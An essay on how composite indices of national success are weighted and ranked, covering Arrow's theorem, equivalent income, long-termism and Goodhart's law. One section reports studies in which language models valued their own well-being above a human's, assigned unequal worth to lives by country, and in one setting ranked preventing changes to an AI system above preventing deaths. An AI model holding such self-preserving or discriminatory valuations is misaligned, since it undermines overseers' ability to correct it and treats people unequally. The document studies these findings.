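With equal weights, Malaysia ranks as more peaceful because its score is lower, at 1.56 to Norway's 1.97. Norway comes out ahead only if w, the weight on safety, is above about 0.69. Someone choosing where to live might reasonably give safety 80 per cent of the weight, but a neighbouring government worried about invasion would not. Malaysia also does better in the index's third domain, ongoing conflict, with 1.225 to Norway's 1.565.

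The Institute tested just over 5,100 versions of the index, one for every combination of the three domain weights in steps of one percentage point. It found that about 70 per cent of country pairs keep their order whatever the weights, a result it describes as similar to the HDI's.

The test includes versions that give one domain all the weight, so a pair can pass only if one country does at least as well as the other in every domain. Among the four comparison countries, Malaysia scores higher than China and the United States in all three domains, and Norway scores higher than the United States in all three. The other three pairs fail, including China and the United States, even though the order of those two is hardly in doubt. The United States is ahead on safety by 0.008 points, so it would overtake China only if safety had at least 96 per cent of the weight.

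The test is therefore strict about the weights of the three domains, but it keeps the weights inside each domain fixed. If the Institute varied all 23 indicator weights freely, a pair of countries would pass only if one did at least as well as the other on every indicator, from homicides to unpaid UN dues, and probably few pairs would. The test behind the 70 per cent figure also doesn't cover the choice of indicators or the rescaling.

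### Where weights come from

Some publishers derive the weights in a combined score from the data, for example with principal component analysis, a statistical method that gives most weight to indicators that vary together. If five indicators rise with national income and a sixth, the treatment of prisoners, does not, the sixth may get very little weight, however important it is. In its review of weighting methods, the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP warns that deriving weights this way leaves the value judgements implicit.

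Many indices, including the HDI, use equal weights. According to Fleurbaey (2026), in *On dashboards and indicators*, the usual justification is that nobody has given a reason for unequal ones. The UN group considers equal weights transparent but "essentially arbitrary". The share each topic gets also depends on how the index is divided into components. If an index gives equal weight to health, education and income, splitting health into physical and mental health raises health's share from a third to a half.

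Experts or members of the public can instead discuss the weights and agree on them, as the peace index's panel does. The group notes that this makes the judgements more explicit, but the result can depend on the framing of the questions and on who takes part. Readers can also choose the weights themselves. Eurofound's *Multidimensional Progress Index (MPI)* (2026) covers six dimensions of progress in the EU, and users can change the weights and see how each country's result changes. These methods don't settle whether the people choosing the weights have the authority to decide for everyone else.

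Finally, researchers can estimate the weights from people's preferences, using their choices, their answers to hypothetical questions or their life satisfaction. Suppose a survey finds that doubling someone's income raises life satisfaction by 0.2 points and that moving from polluted to clean air raises it by 0.1. Clean air is then worth as much as an income rise of about 41 per cent, since two such rises in a row would double income.

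### Equivalent income

Economists use such estimates to calculate *equivalent income*. This is the income that would leave a person as well off as now, by their own standards, if everything else in their life were at a good reference level. For someone who earns $30,000 and breathes polluted air, the figures above give

equivalent income = 30,000 × 2^(−0.1 ÷ 0.2) = $21,200

A neighbour with clean air and $25,000 therefore counts as better off. Fleurbaey sees a great advantage in needing only the weight of each dimension relative to income. One drawback is that someone has to choose the reference levels. Another is that people may have adapted to hardship. If Sen's widows in Bengal regarded their poor health as normal, they might have said they would pay nothing to improve it, and their equivalent income would then have equalled their actual income.

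The HDI averages each dimension across the population and then combines the averages. With equivalent income, researchers combine the dimensions for each person first and then summarise the population. Like the household counts in the Multidimensional Poverty Index, this takes account of whether the same people are both poor and ill. Suppose two towns each have one resident with an income of $20,000 and one with $40,000. The poorer resident is ill in one town and the richer resident is ill in the other, and each ill resident would give up a quarter of their income to be healthy.

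| Way of averaging the two equivalent incomes | Poorer resident ill ($15,000 and $40,000) | Richer resident ill ($20,000 and $30,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | $27,500 | $25,000 |
| Geometric mean | $24,500 | $24,500 |
| Harmonic mean (r = −1) | $21,800 | $24,000 |

An index built like the HDI would give both towns the same score. The arithmetic mean of equivalent incomes gives a higher score to the town where the poorer resident is ill, because a quarter of the richer resident's income is more money than a quarter of the poorer resident's. Only a mean with r below 0 gives the other town the higher score. Economists call the choice of r the degree of *inequality aversion*, and surveys of what people would pay for their own health cannot determine it.

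Da Costa (2025), in *Beyond GDP and Life Expectancy*, used equivalent income to compare the European Union with the United States. The reference was a society with no income inequality and the lowest death rate recorded anywhere at each age. The United States has the higher average income, but the EU often came out ahead once the measure included how long people live and inequality in both income and lifespan. Da Costa assumed that income and lifespan are unrelated within each society. Poor people tend to die younger, though, and Da Costa expects that allowing for this would strengthen the results.

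Equivalent income doesn't remove the feature that troubled Ravallion. In Da Costa's model, the value of a life is its length multiplied by the value of a year at a given income, counted from a subsistence level. If the value of a year rises with the logarithm of income, the price of losing one year is

y × ln(y ÷ subsistence income) ÷ length of life

This is almost the HDI's formula, and it too puts a very low price on a longer life in countries close to subsistence. The price accurately describes how little money poor people can spare for living longer. It becomes objectionable if someone adds up these dollar values across rich and poor countries to decide whose lives to extend.

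### The UN debate on a headline indicator

A dashboard of separate indicators can't show whether a country is better off overall when health improves but the air gets worse. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP therefore recommended developing a limited number of *headline indicators* to accompany its dashboard of 31 indicators and summarise it for the public and decision-makers. After long discussion, its members did not agree on which to choose, and they published two options as illustrations.

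The simpler option takes household disposable income per head, then raises it if income inequality is below a fixed global reference and lowers it if inequality is above. Countries could use this option soon because the data are widely available. The broader option then lowers the result when a country falls short of a benchmark in health, environmental quality or other areas. For the broader option, the group refers to *Beyond GDP: a synthetic index to measure multidimensional progress*, a 2026 paper by Benoît Decerf, Marc Fleurbaey, Carol Graham and Nora Lustig.

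This example uses invented figures and a simple formula to show how such an adjustment could work. Household income is $20,000 per head. The Gini index, which measures income inequality from 0 to 1, is 0.40, compared with a global reference of 0.36. Life expectancy is four years below the benchmark. People value each missing year at 3 per cent of income and the country's shortfall in air quality at 5 per cent.

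Adjusted for inequality: 20,000 × (1 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.36) = $18,750

Adjusted for health: 18,750 × 0.88 = $16,500

Adjusted for air quality: 16,500 × 0.95 = $15,675

Suppose average income rises by 4 per cent the next year, but most of the gain goes to the rich and the Gini index rises to 0.43. The headline indicator still falls by 1.2 per cent, to about $15,490.

The group acknowledges that weights reflecting people's preferences are hard to estimate. Researchers have estimated them for life expectancy, but not yet for some other areas. The group doesn't describe a bonus for exceeding a benchmark in health or the environment. If the benchmark were the global median, as the group suggests it could be, Norway's score on this index would probably not rise if its people lived longer.

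All four economists behind the broader option worked on the group's report. Lustig was co-chair, Graham was chief editor, and Decerf and Fleurbaey were advisers. The group still did not adopt their option, which suggests the disagreement was deep.

Fleurbaey argues that a government with only a dashboard has to weigh the indicators anyway. If its decisions are consistent, they imply a ranking that someone could write down as a formula. This is a good argument against the idea that a dashboard avoids value judgements. It is a weaker argument for publishing a single number, because a government may treat some things as limits instead of weighing them. For example, it might refuse to permit torture however much it would raise incomes, and no ordinary weighted average can express that.

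Fleurbaey also wants several numbers rather than one, with a separate indicator for each major view of a good society, including the egalitarian, libertarian, meritocratic and utilitarian views. In the simplest libertarian version, a person's advantage is their income after tax divided by their income before tax, so a heavily taxed millionaire counts as worse off than a lightly taxed cleaner. A utilitarian could use average life satisfaction, which Burger, Courchesne and colleagues (2026), in *Using Subjective Well-being as a Headline Indicator in Dashboards*, favour as the headline indicator. Samans, Ben Rouin and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing Beyond GDP towards a Multidimensional Living Standards Index*, propose a headline measure called Gross National Sustainable Development.

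According to Felice's *The Misty Grail* (2016), none of GDP's earlier rivals replaced it. There may also be limits to what one number can cover. Blanchet and Fleurbaey think that equivalent income fits well with national accounts, but that an overall measure of sustainability would need projections far beyond what statistical offices now produce.

### Six measures of the comparison countries

The table lists six measures for the comparison countries. These measures come from different years and partly overlap, so they can show how weights affect a combined score but would make a poor index.

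| Measure | Norway | United States | Malaysia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person (US$) | 87,000 | 86,000 | 12,000 | 13,000 |
| Peace score, 2026 (lower is better) | 1.688 | 2.535 | 1.513 | 2.231 |
| Life rating, 0 to 10 | 7.242 | 6.816 | 6.005 | 6.074 |
| Say most people can be trusted | 72% | 37% | 20% | 64% |
| Health security score, 2019 | 65 | 84 | 62 | 48 |
| Freedom House score, 2025 | 99 | 84 | 53 | 9 |

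One way to combine the six measures is to take the logarithm of GDP, scale each measure so that the best of the four countries gets 100 and the worst gets 0, and then take the arithmetic mean. In the last three rows of the next table, one measure has half the weight and the other five have a tenth each.

| Weights | Norway | United States | Malaysia | China | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 88 | 64 | 31 | 21 | Norway, US, Malaysia, China |
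| Half on peace | 86 | 38 | 59 | 24 | Norway, Malaysia, US, China |
| Half on health security | 72 | 78 | 34 | 12 | US, Norway, Malaysia, China |
| Half on trust | 93 | 51 | 19 | 46 | Norway, US, China, Malaysia |

Each set of weights ranks the four countries in a different order. A geometric mean would be useless with this rescaling, because Malaysia, the United States and China are each the worst of the four on at least one measure, so all three would score zero.

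The order can also change when the weights stay the same but the scale of one measure changes. In the version with half the weight on peace, Malaysia leads the United States by 59 to 38. If the bottom of the peace scale were Russia's score of 3.367 instead of the American score, the United States would get 45 for peace instead of 0. Its total would rise to 61 and it would overtake Malaysia, although nothing in either country had changed. Only the order of Norway and China is fixed, because Norway does better on all six measures and China could not overtake it under any weights.

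## Who decides what counts as success

In the six-measure comparison, the order of the four countries depended on which measure got half the weight. Which measure should count most depends on what makes a society successful. The data can't settle that question, and philosophers have given several incompatible answers to it.

### Rival standards

*Welfarism*, as Amartya Sen named it, is the view that only how well people's lives go matters. Welfarists disagree about what makes a life go well. Some say satisfaction, some say getting what one wants, and others say objective goods such as health, friendship and knowledge, which benefit people whether or not they care about them. But all welfarists think courts, elections and traditions matter only through their effects on people's lives.

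The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights are limits on what anyone may do to a person, rather than one more good to maximise. A welfarist would judge El Salvador's crackdown by weighing the murders it prevented against the suffering of the detainees and their families. On Nozick's view, imprisoning an innocent man is wrong even if it saves several lives. An ordinary weighted average cannot express this kind of limit, or a refusal to permit torture.

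Others think that coherence, resilience and cooperation are valuable in themselves. To test this, imagine an island where everyone sincerely accepts the same religious law. They trust each other and return lost wallets. When a typhoon flattens their villages, they rebuild them together within weeks. But the law forbids painkillers and most medicine, and assigns everyone a trade and a spouse at fourteen. Most people die before fifty, and the islanders rate their lives at 2 out of 10 on average.

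The island would score well on most measures of coherence, resilience and cooperation but badly on efficiency, because the islanders could live much better if they dropped the law. But the efficiency score measures welfare, so someone who values cooperation for its own sake can't appeal to it here.

Few people would call the island a success, so the three properties are not enough. They could still have some value of their own alongside welfare. Testing this would mean comparing two societies whose members live equally well, now and later, but only one of which is cohesive. Many people would prefer the cohesive one, but that may be because they still expect the other to suffer from its divisions. It therefore seems reasonable to treat system metrics mainly as evidence about how well people will live in the future.

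### Arrow's theorem

People who disagree about the standard might hope to combine their opinions fairly. Suppose three people use the scores given earlier to rank Malaysia, China and the United States. One cares only about peace, one only about trust and one only about preparedness for epidemics.

| What the person cares about | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | Malaysia | China | United States |
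| Trust | China | United States | Malaysia |
| Preparedness | United States | Malaysia | China |

Two of the three rank Malaysia above China, two rank China above the United States, and two rank the United States above Malaysia. These majorities form a cycle, so majority voting produces no ranking.

In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty isn't peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for the group, and set four conditions:

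- The rule works whatever rankings people hold.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's ranking always prevails.

No rule satisfies all four conditions, though each sounds modest. Suppose we add up each country's positions in the three rankings, and the lowest total wins. Malaysia, China and the United States then tie on 6. If we add Norway, which comes second for peace, first for trust and second for preparedness, the totals become 5 for Norway, 8 for Malaysia and the United States, and 9 for China. China has fallen behind two countries it was level with, which breaks the third condition because those three are still in the same order in each ranking.

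Majority voting still meets all the theorem's conditions when there are only two options. It also gives a consistent ranking if everyone's opinions fit on a single scale, such as from lower to higher taxes, and each person likes options less the further they are from that person's favourite. But disagreements about what makes a society successful often don't fit on a single scale.

### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

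Arrow's rules use only the order in which people rank the options. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen showed that including the strength of each person's preferences doesn't help if everyone has a private scale. Being able to compare one person's gains with another's does help. For example, the same three people could rate how well they would live in each country on a scale where a point means the same for all of them.

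| Person | Malaysia | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about peace | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Cares about trust | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Cares about preparedness | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 20 | 18 | 16 |

The totals give a consistent ranking with Malaysia first, but someone has to decide that the points are comparable. If each point from the person who cares about trust stood for twice as much welfare, the totals would be 24, 25 and 21, and China would lead. Someone also has to decide whether to add the ratings up. A person who cares most about whoever is worst off would put China first even with the original points, because its lowest rating is 5 and the others' are 4 and 3.

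Sen pointed out that rough comparisons can be enough. In the example, Malaysia stays ahead of China on total points unless a point from the person who cares about trust is worth more than about 1.7 points from anyone else. We make such comparisons all the time, for instance when we judge that a starving man needs a meal more than a rich man does, and every national average of life satisfaction depends on them.

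### Experts, governments, assemblies and surveys

Whoever chooses the standard has to make these judgements. In November 2010 the British government asked the Office for National Statistics to measure national well-being, and the Office spent about five months asking the public what mattered to them. It held 175 events and received around 34,000 responses. People often mentioned health, relationships, work, economic security and the environment. The statisticians then chose ten areas of life, including health, personal finance and the natural environment, and about forty indicators to measure them.

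Fewer than one in a thousand residents took part, and these volunteers may not have been typical. The Office also asked them what mattered but not how much of one thing they would give up for another, so their answers could not be used to set weights. The Office began asking four questions about personal well-being in its household survey in April 2011, three months before it published its findings from the debate. The public influenced the list of topics, but experts largely decided what to measure.

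Experts are the right people to judge whether an indicator is accurate, but they have no special authority to decide how many more people it is worth imprisoning to prevent one murder. An elected government has more authority, but it has an interest in choosing indicators that make it look good. A survey can reach a representative sample, although most respondents will spend only a few minutes on trade-offs they may never have considered.

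A citizens' assembly gives randomly selected people time to hear evidence and argue. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country legalise abortion, and the next year 66 per cent of voters backed removing the constitutional ban. But an assembly of that size has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, and its organisers choose the witnesses. For a national score, it seems best for an assembly to propose the aims, a parliament to adopt them and an independent statistical office to choose the indicators. Arrow's theorem applies to all three, so each should publish how it dealt with disagreement.

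### If an AI system supplies the standard

A government could also ask a language model which outcomes are better. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a set of 500 that included a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and the gift of a kayak. They told the models to answer only "A" or "B", and generally asked each question several times and in both orders. They then fitted a number, called a *utility*, to each outcome so that the differences between utilities predicted the models' choices. The largest models were very consistent, and those that chose x over y and y over z hardly ever chose z over x.

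To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives and fitted a curve for each country:

utility = a × ln(number of lives) + b

If a is the same for two countries, one life in one country equals e raised to the power (difference in b ÷ a) lives in the other. With a equal to 1, a difference of 2.3 gives a ratio of 10, and half that difference gives a ratio of 3.2. Small differences in the fitted numbers can therefore produce large exchange rates.

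GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan. They also implied that lives in Pakistan were worth more than lives in China, and lives in China more than lives in the United States. GPT-4o's own well-being was implied to be worth more than a middle-class American's. Mazeika and colleagues found that the implied utilities barely changed when they translated the questions into other languages, relabelled the options or put unrelated computer code before the questions.

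In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell suspected that the forced choice had created the hierarchy. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. It chose "no preference" for every pair. When they removed the neutral option, a hierarchy reappeared.

Mazeika and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that a model with no preference tends to pick the same letter every time, which averages out to an even split when researchers present the options in both orders. If they are right, forcing a choice wouldn't by itself create a hierarchy, and the model does favour some countries when it can't decline to choose. But GPT-4o evidently doesn't favour them when it can treat lives as equal. A government that asked it to rank countries for aid would get the hierarchy only if the request ruled out ties.

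A model's valuations also depend on the task in which the question appears. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make similar choices, either as standalone questions or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of outcomes hardly changed across these five settings, but for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. The dollar price of a human life nearly doubled between some settings.

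Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the strangest result. In the school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI system above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three settings.

In a separate test, Trhlik and colleagues had the models compare countries on traits such as beauty and democracy. For one model, changing the task made a significant difference in 37 per cent of comparisons, while rephrasing the question did so in 10 per cent. This sensitivity to the task is a problem for a national score because an official could try several tasks and keep the answer that suited the government.

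Other evidence suggests that these rankings don't work like human motives. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) told seven models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving lives of a given nationality, if their essay or translation won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. When the researchers instead urged the models to do well, the judges preferred the result 77 per cent of the time. This is somewhat reassuring about AI systems that act by themselves, but less so about a model that supplies a standard, because the government would use the model's stated ranking.

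Asking models from several countries may not produce very different answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models are more similar than those of smaller models, perhaps because developers train them on overlapping text. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) tested models in English and Chinese with questions from two surveys of moral values, and reports that American values persist in Chinese models. *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* proposes comparing models' answers with World Values Survey samples from each country. This would show whose opinions a model's answers resemble, but a model that matched the majority would also reproduce any prejudice against minorities.

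Mazeika and colleagues tried to replace a model's values with those of a citizens' assembly. For each question, they used a second model to simulate six American citizens, with profiles drawn from census data, and trained the first model on the votes. Its agreement with the majority rose from 73 to 91 per cent. But no real citizens took part, and the simulated ones voted without discussion, so the procedure lacks the authority and deliberation that make real assemblies attractive.

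### People who do not exist yet

No survey or assembly can include someone who will be born in 2150. One way to take such people into account is to track what they will inherit. *Mis-measuring Our Lives*, the report of a commission led by Stiglitz, Sen and the economist Jean-Paul Fitoussi, recommended a separate dashboard for this. According to *Mis-measuring Our Lives (Reframed)*, it should show changes in the "stocks" that underpin human well-being, such as forests, machines and skills. The commission compared a single number combining present and future well-being to a car gauge that adds the speed to the petrol left in the tank.

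In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that future people matter as much as we do and that there could be far more of them. If a trillion people could live after us, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would be worth 100 million lives on average. On this view, a civilisation's success depends far more on whether it avoids extinction or irreversible collapse than on how content its people are this year. Ord's rough judgement was that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years is about one in six.

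The philosopher William MacAskill argues in the essay series *Better Futures* (2025) that survival is not enough. Suppose humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, and its future if it survives will be 30 per cent as good as it could be. The expected value is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Removing all risk of extinction would raise this to 0.30, while making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would raise it to 0.90. The 30 per cent is invented, and nobody knows how to measure the true figure. MacAskill thinks it is probably low because one serious moral mistake, such as mistreating a huge class of beings, could waste most of a future's value.

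Since we don't know what the best future looks like, MacAskill suggests aiming for what he calls *viatopia*, a state of society that is on course for a very good future. Such a society would face little risk of catastrophe, spread power widely, and preserve many options and moral views while people worked out what to do. This test of success differs from any welfare metric, but we can't apply it by counting options. A country that acquires nuclear weapons gains an option, and few people would call that progress, so someone still has to decide which options are worth keeping.

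Some people who put the present first agree with the philosopher Jan Narveson that morality is about making people happy and doesn't require us to create more happy people. If so, nobody is wronged by never being born, and the trillion possible lives don't count in the calculation. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out an awkward consequence of this view. A policy of using up resources also changes who meets whom and which children they have, so the people who later live in the depleted world would not otherwise have existed. It is therefore hard to say that the policy made them worse off.

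A more practical reply is that we can check whether a vaccine saved a child, but not whether an estimated chance of one in ten thousand is right. A government could excuse almost any hardship now by citing benefits in a distant future. This is a good reason to distrust such calculations, but it doesn't make extinction unimportant. Extinction would also kill everyone now alive, so cutting its probability by one percentage point would save about 80 million people on average. The two sides can therefore agree on much safety spending. They disagree more about how much living people should give up so that later generations exist or flourish.

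### Fixing one metric permanently

Future people could also suffer if we choose a standard now and make it impossible to change. Compilers could revise the international rules for national accounts, yet until 2025 the rules did not subtract the depletion of natural resources in calculating net domestic product. If governments in 1950 had bound their successors to GDP for ever, that omission would have been permanent. Any metric we chose today would probably contain mistakes that our descendants would find just as obvious.

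MacAskill has warned that advanced AI could make such a commitment last, because an AI system could keep pursuing the same goal without ageing. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were less likely to choose outcomes in which their preferences later reversed. They add that this does not mean current models actively resist changes to their values.

If metrics are easy to revise, a government could drop an indicator as soon as it became embarrassing. Constitutions deal with a similar problem by making some rules hard but not impossible to change. A country could require an independent review of its metrics every ten years and publish any retired indicator for ten years after its retirement, so that voters could see how it had changed.

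### Whether any list of metrics can be complete

Daniel Schmachtenberger, a co-founder of the Civilization Research Institute, argues that no revision would produce a complete list. He made the argument in a conversation at The Stoa, an online discussion series. Civilization Emerging's *Health Index* describes its topic as a hypothetical index of a society's health. *The Structural Incompleteness of Optimization Metrics*, an AI-assisted summary of the conversation, compares his claim to a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. Gödel proved that if a set of formal rules is consistent and rich enough for arithmetic, and a machine could list the rules, then some truths can't be proved from them. Likewise, according to the summary, no finite definition of the good can capture everything that is good. The summary defines *wisdom* as the difference between what the best metrics recommend and the right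 choice.

The analogy doesn't prove the claim, because Gödel's theorem is about arithmetic, not values. Someone who believes that only happiness matters has a complete one-item list, even if happiness is hard to measure. The claim is more convincing as a generalisation from experience, since every index discussed so far leaves out something that many people care about.

In The Great Simplification's *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023), a podcast transcript, Schmachtenberger gives an example that doesn't depend on Gödel. The budget of an organisation that fights world hunger may depend on how many people it feeds. Without anyone being dishonest, the organisation can raise that number with fertilisers and pesticides that damage the soil and kill pollinating insects.

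This is a strong argument against relying on metrics alone, but not against using them. An incomplete list of metrics can still reveal a famine or a rise in murders that a government would rather ignore. Schmachtenberger seems to accept that metrics are useful, since *Addiction Rates as a Proxy for Human Agency*, another AI-assisted summary of the conversation, uses addiction as an inverse indicator of how free people are from compulsion.

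If a society relies on wisdom instead of metrics, any leader can claim to be wise when the figures are bad, because nobody can observe the difference between what the metrics recommend and the right choice. A government should be free to overrule its indicators, but it should have to say publicly what good it is protecting that the indicators leave out, and what evidence would show that it was mistaken.

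## Why optimising a score damages what it measures

A government has to understand how acting on its indicators makes them misleading before it can know when to overrule them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides Goodhart's law into four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They often occur together but have different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

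### Regressional: choosing lucky errors

In the *regressional* variant, anyone who chooses the highest scores also tends to choose the largest errors. Suppose a government tries a hundred neighbourhood programmes and uses a survey to measure how much each one raises trust. Then

measured gain = true gain + error

The programmes at the top of the list are probably better than average, but they probably also had lucky errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for the case where true gains and errors are independent and both follow the bell curve. If the errors average zero, it is

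expected true gain = mean + (measured gain − mean) × V ÷ (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true gains and E is the variance of the errors. If the two are equal, the fraction is one half, so a programme that measures two points above the mean will on average deliver only one. Interviewing four times as many people would cut E to a quarter of its size, and the same measurement would then promise 1.6 points.

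*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, calls this the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' theorem can correct for it. In practice, this means shrinking each measurement with the formula before comparing programmes. Suppose one programme measures three points above the mean in a small survey with an error variance of 4, and another measures two points above in a larger survey with an error variance of 1. If V is 1, the expected gains are 0.6 and 1.0, so the second programme is the better choice.

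Regressional errors make the goal improve less than the score suggests, but they don't damage it. Gao and colleagues point out that the goal would always rise with the proxy if this were the only variant at work. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call a similar case "benign" in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. In that case, the correlation between proxy and goal shrinks towards zero among the very highest scores, but choosing higher scores still improves the goal.

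### Extremal: leaving the range of past experience

The *extremal* variant occurs when a score reaches values at which its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms. In one, the relationship was always more complicated than the score assumes, but the difference was too small to notice. Suppose a food reserve of x months gives a country a net benefit of 10x − x²/2, because spoilage and storage costs grow with the reserve. Researchers who have only seen reserves of up to two months might build a resilience score of 10x. At two months the score is 20 and the true benefit is 18, but at twenty months the score is 200 and the true benefit is zero.

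In the other form, the relationship changes at some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The ceiling on the Global Peace Index's imprisonment score is a similar boundary. Extremal errors are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because they appear in conditions nobody has yet observed.

### Causal: changing the sign and not the thing

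In the *causal* variant, the government's action breaks the link between measure and goal. Suppose it scores cooperation by the share of lost wallets that receptionists report to the owner. Receptionists who care about strangers are more likely to do this, so the score is informative while nobody is trying to raise it. If the government then orders every front desk to email the owner within a day, the score will rise to nearly 100 per cent, but people will be no more willing to help strangers in other ways. Falsifying the figures would break the link more directly.

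The link can also weaken when a policy works and the government understands why. Suppose fair courts make people both more cooperative and more likely to return wallets. If the government gives every city excellent courts, cooperation and wallet returns will both rise. But the remaining differences between cities will have other causes, so the wallet score will be a poorer guide to where cooperation is low.

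### Adversarial: other people's aims

The *adversarial* variant involves someone else whose aims differ from the government's. Suppose a government scores a power company's resilience by its average time to restore supply, and pays a bonus for a low average. After a year with a single ten-hour power cut, the average is ten hours. If the company had also caused nine needless one-hour cuts, the average would have been 1.9 hours, a far better score, although customers would have spent nearly twice as long without electricity.

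Manheim and Garrabrant call this a *cobra effect*, after a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. Damage can also occur without a bonus. A construction firm that knows how the government scores flood defences can promote designs that are profitable for it and overrated by the score. When the government picks the highest-scoring designs, it is then partly selecting for the firm's profit.

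### Errors with heavy tails

With regressional errors, the formula gives real gains however hard a government selects, because it assumes a bell curve, under which very large errors are extremely rare. Many quantities in economics and public life have *heavy tails*, so extreme values are much more common. Measured Irish GDP grew by about a quarter in 2015, mainly because a few multinational companies moved assets there. An error of that size would overwhelm any real difference between two countries' policies.

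In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analysed choosing only options that score above a threshold, then steadily raising the threshold. They proved that if the score's errors are independent of the true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, the expected true value of the chosen options falls back towards the average of all options as the threshold rises. If the errors have light enough tails and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without limit.

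The table shows both cases for policies whose true gains follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the middle column, the errors follow the same curve. In the last column, the errors have a heavy tail, in which an error twice as large is eight times as rare. The figures are approximate.

| Lowest score accepted | Average true gain, bell-curve errors | Average true gain, heavy-tailed errors |
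|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.3 |
| 30 | 15 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

With heavy-tailed errors, a policy that scores 100 is almost certainly an ordinary policy with an enormous error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. With bell-curve errors, even a score of 10 would almost never occur, so an astonishingly good result should itself make a government suspicious.

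The result depends on errors being independent of the goal, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false for the AI systems they study. Without that independence, selecting for high scores can fail even when errors are light-tailed. They describe a case in which only middling options have errors, so middling options get the highest scores.

Dependence between the error and the goal can also make selecting for high scores much more harmful. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is lowest. Strong selection then drives the goal towards its minimum. For one choice of parameters, doubling the score threshold cuts the goal's expected value to a quarter. Trust surveys could have the same problem. If frightened people exaggerate their trust in their government most, the highest scores may come from some of the countries where people have the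 least reason to trust it.

### Goods that the score leaves out

A score can do harm even if it perfectly measures everything it includes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an optimiser acting for a person who cares about several goods. The optimiser's score counts only some of them. All the goods draw on shared resources, and the optimiser raises the score as far as those resources allow. The paper proves that if this process settles, every omitted good ends at its lowest possible level, because the optimiser can convert whatever is left of it into something the score counts.

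Suppose a government divides a budget of 90 between clinics, schools and flood defences. The benefit from each is the square root of the spending on it, so returns diminish. The score counts only clinics and schools, because nobody has worked out how to measure flood protection.

| Clinics | Schools | Flood defences | Score | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25 | 49 | 9.0 | 16.0 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 11.0 | 16.4 |
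| 40 | 40 | 10 | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| 45 | 45 | 0 | 13.4 | 13.4 |

The first change helps, because the government was spending too much on flood defences. Every change after that raises the score and lowers the true total, even though nobody has cheated or made a measurement error. In the last step, the score rises by 6 per cent and the true total falls by 15 per cent.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which optimisation eventually pushes welfare below any given level. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is either undesirable or requires more resources than are available. Diminishing returns ensure this if the goods contribute separately to welfare and increasing each one always takes at least some minimum amount of resources. At least one omitted good must also be able to fall far enough. In the budget example, spending can't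 go below zero, so the loss is limited.

### Neth's conditions for harm

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that this theorem misses the main point. Neth thinks it is too weak in one way, because it shows only that optimisation would be harmful if omitted goods could fall far enough, and perhaps they can't. Neth also thinks it is too strong, because it rules out any view that limits how bad things can get. Neth proposes two other conditions.

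*Minimal Balance* holds if every best achievable state contains more than the minimum of at least one omitted good. If so, maximising the score can't produce the best result. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted good is above its minimum today, and every achievable state with that good at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the score will then eventually leave society worse off than if nobody had maximised it.

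Both conditions hold in the budget example. The best division gives 30 to flood defences, and no division that gives them nothing has a total above 13.4, which is less than the government's starting total of 16.0. But if the government had started with 81 for clinics, 4 for schools and 5 for flood defences, the total would have been 13.2, and maximising the score would have raised that total slightly. Minimal Balance would still hold but Actual Balance would not, so maximising a crude score is less dangerous for a badly run country than for a well-run one.

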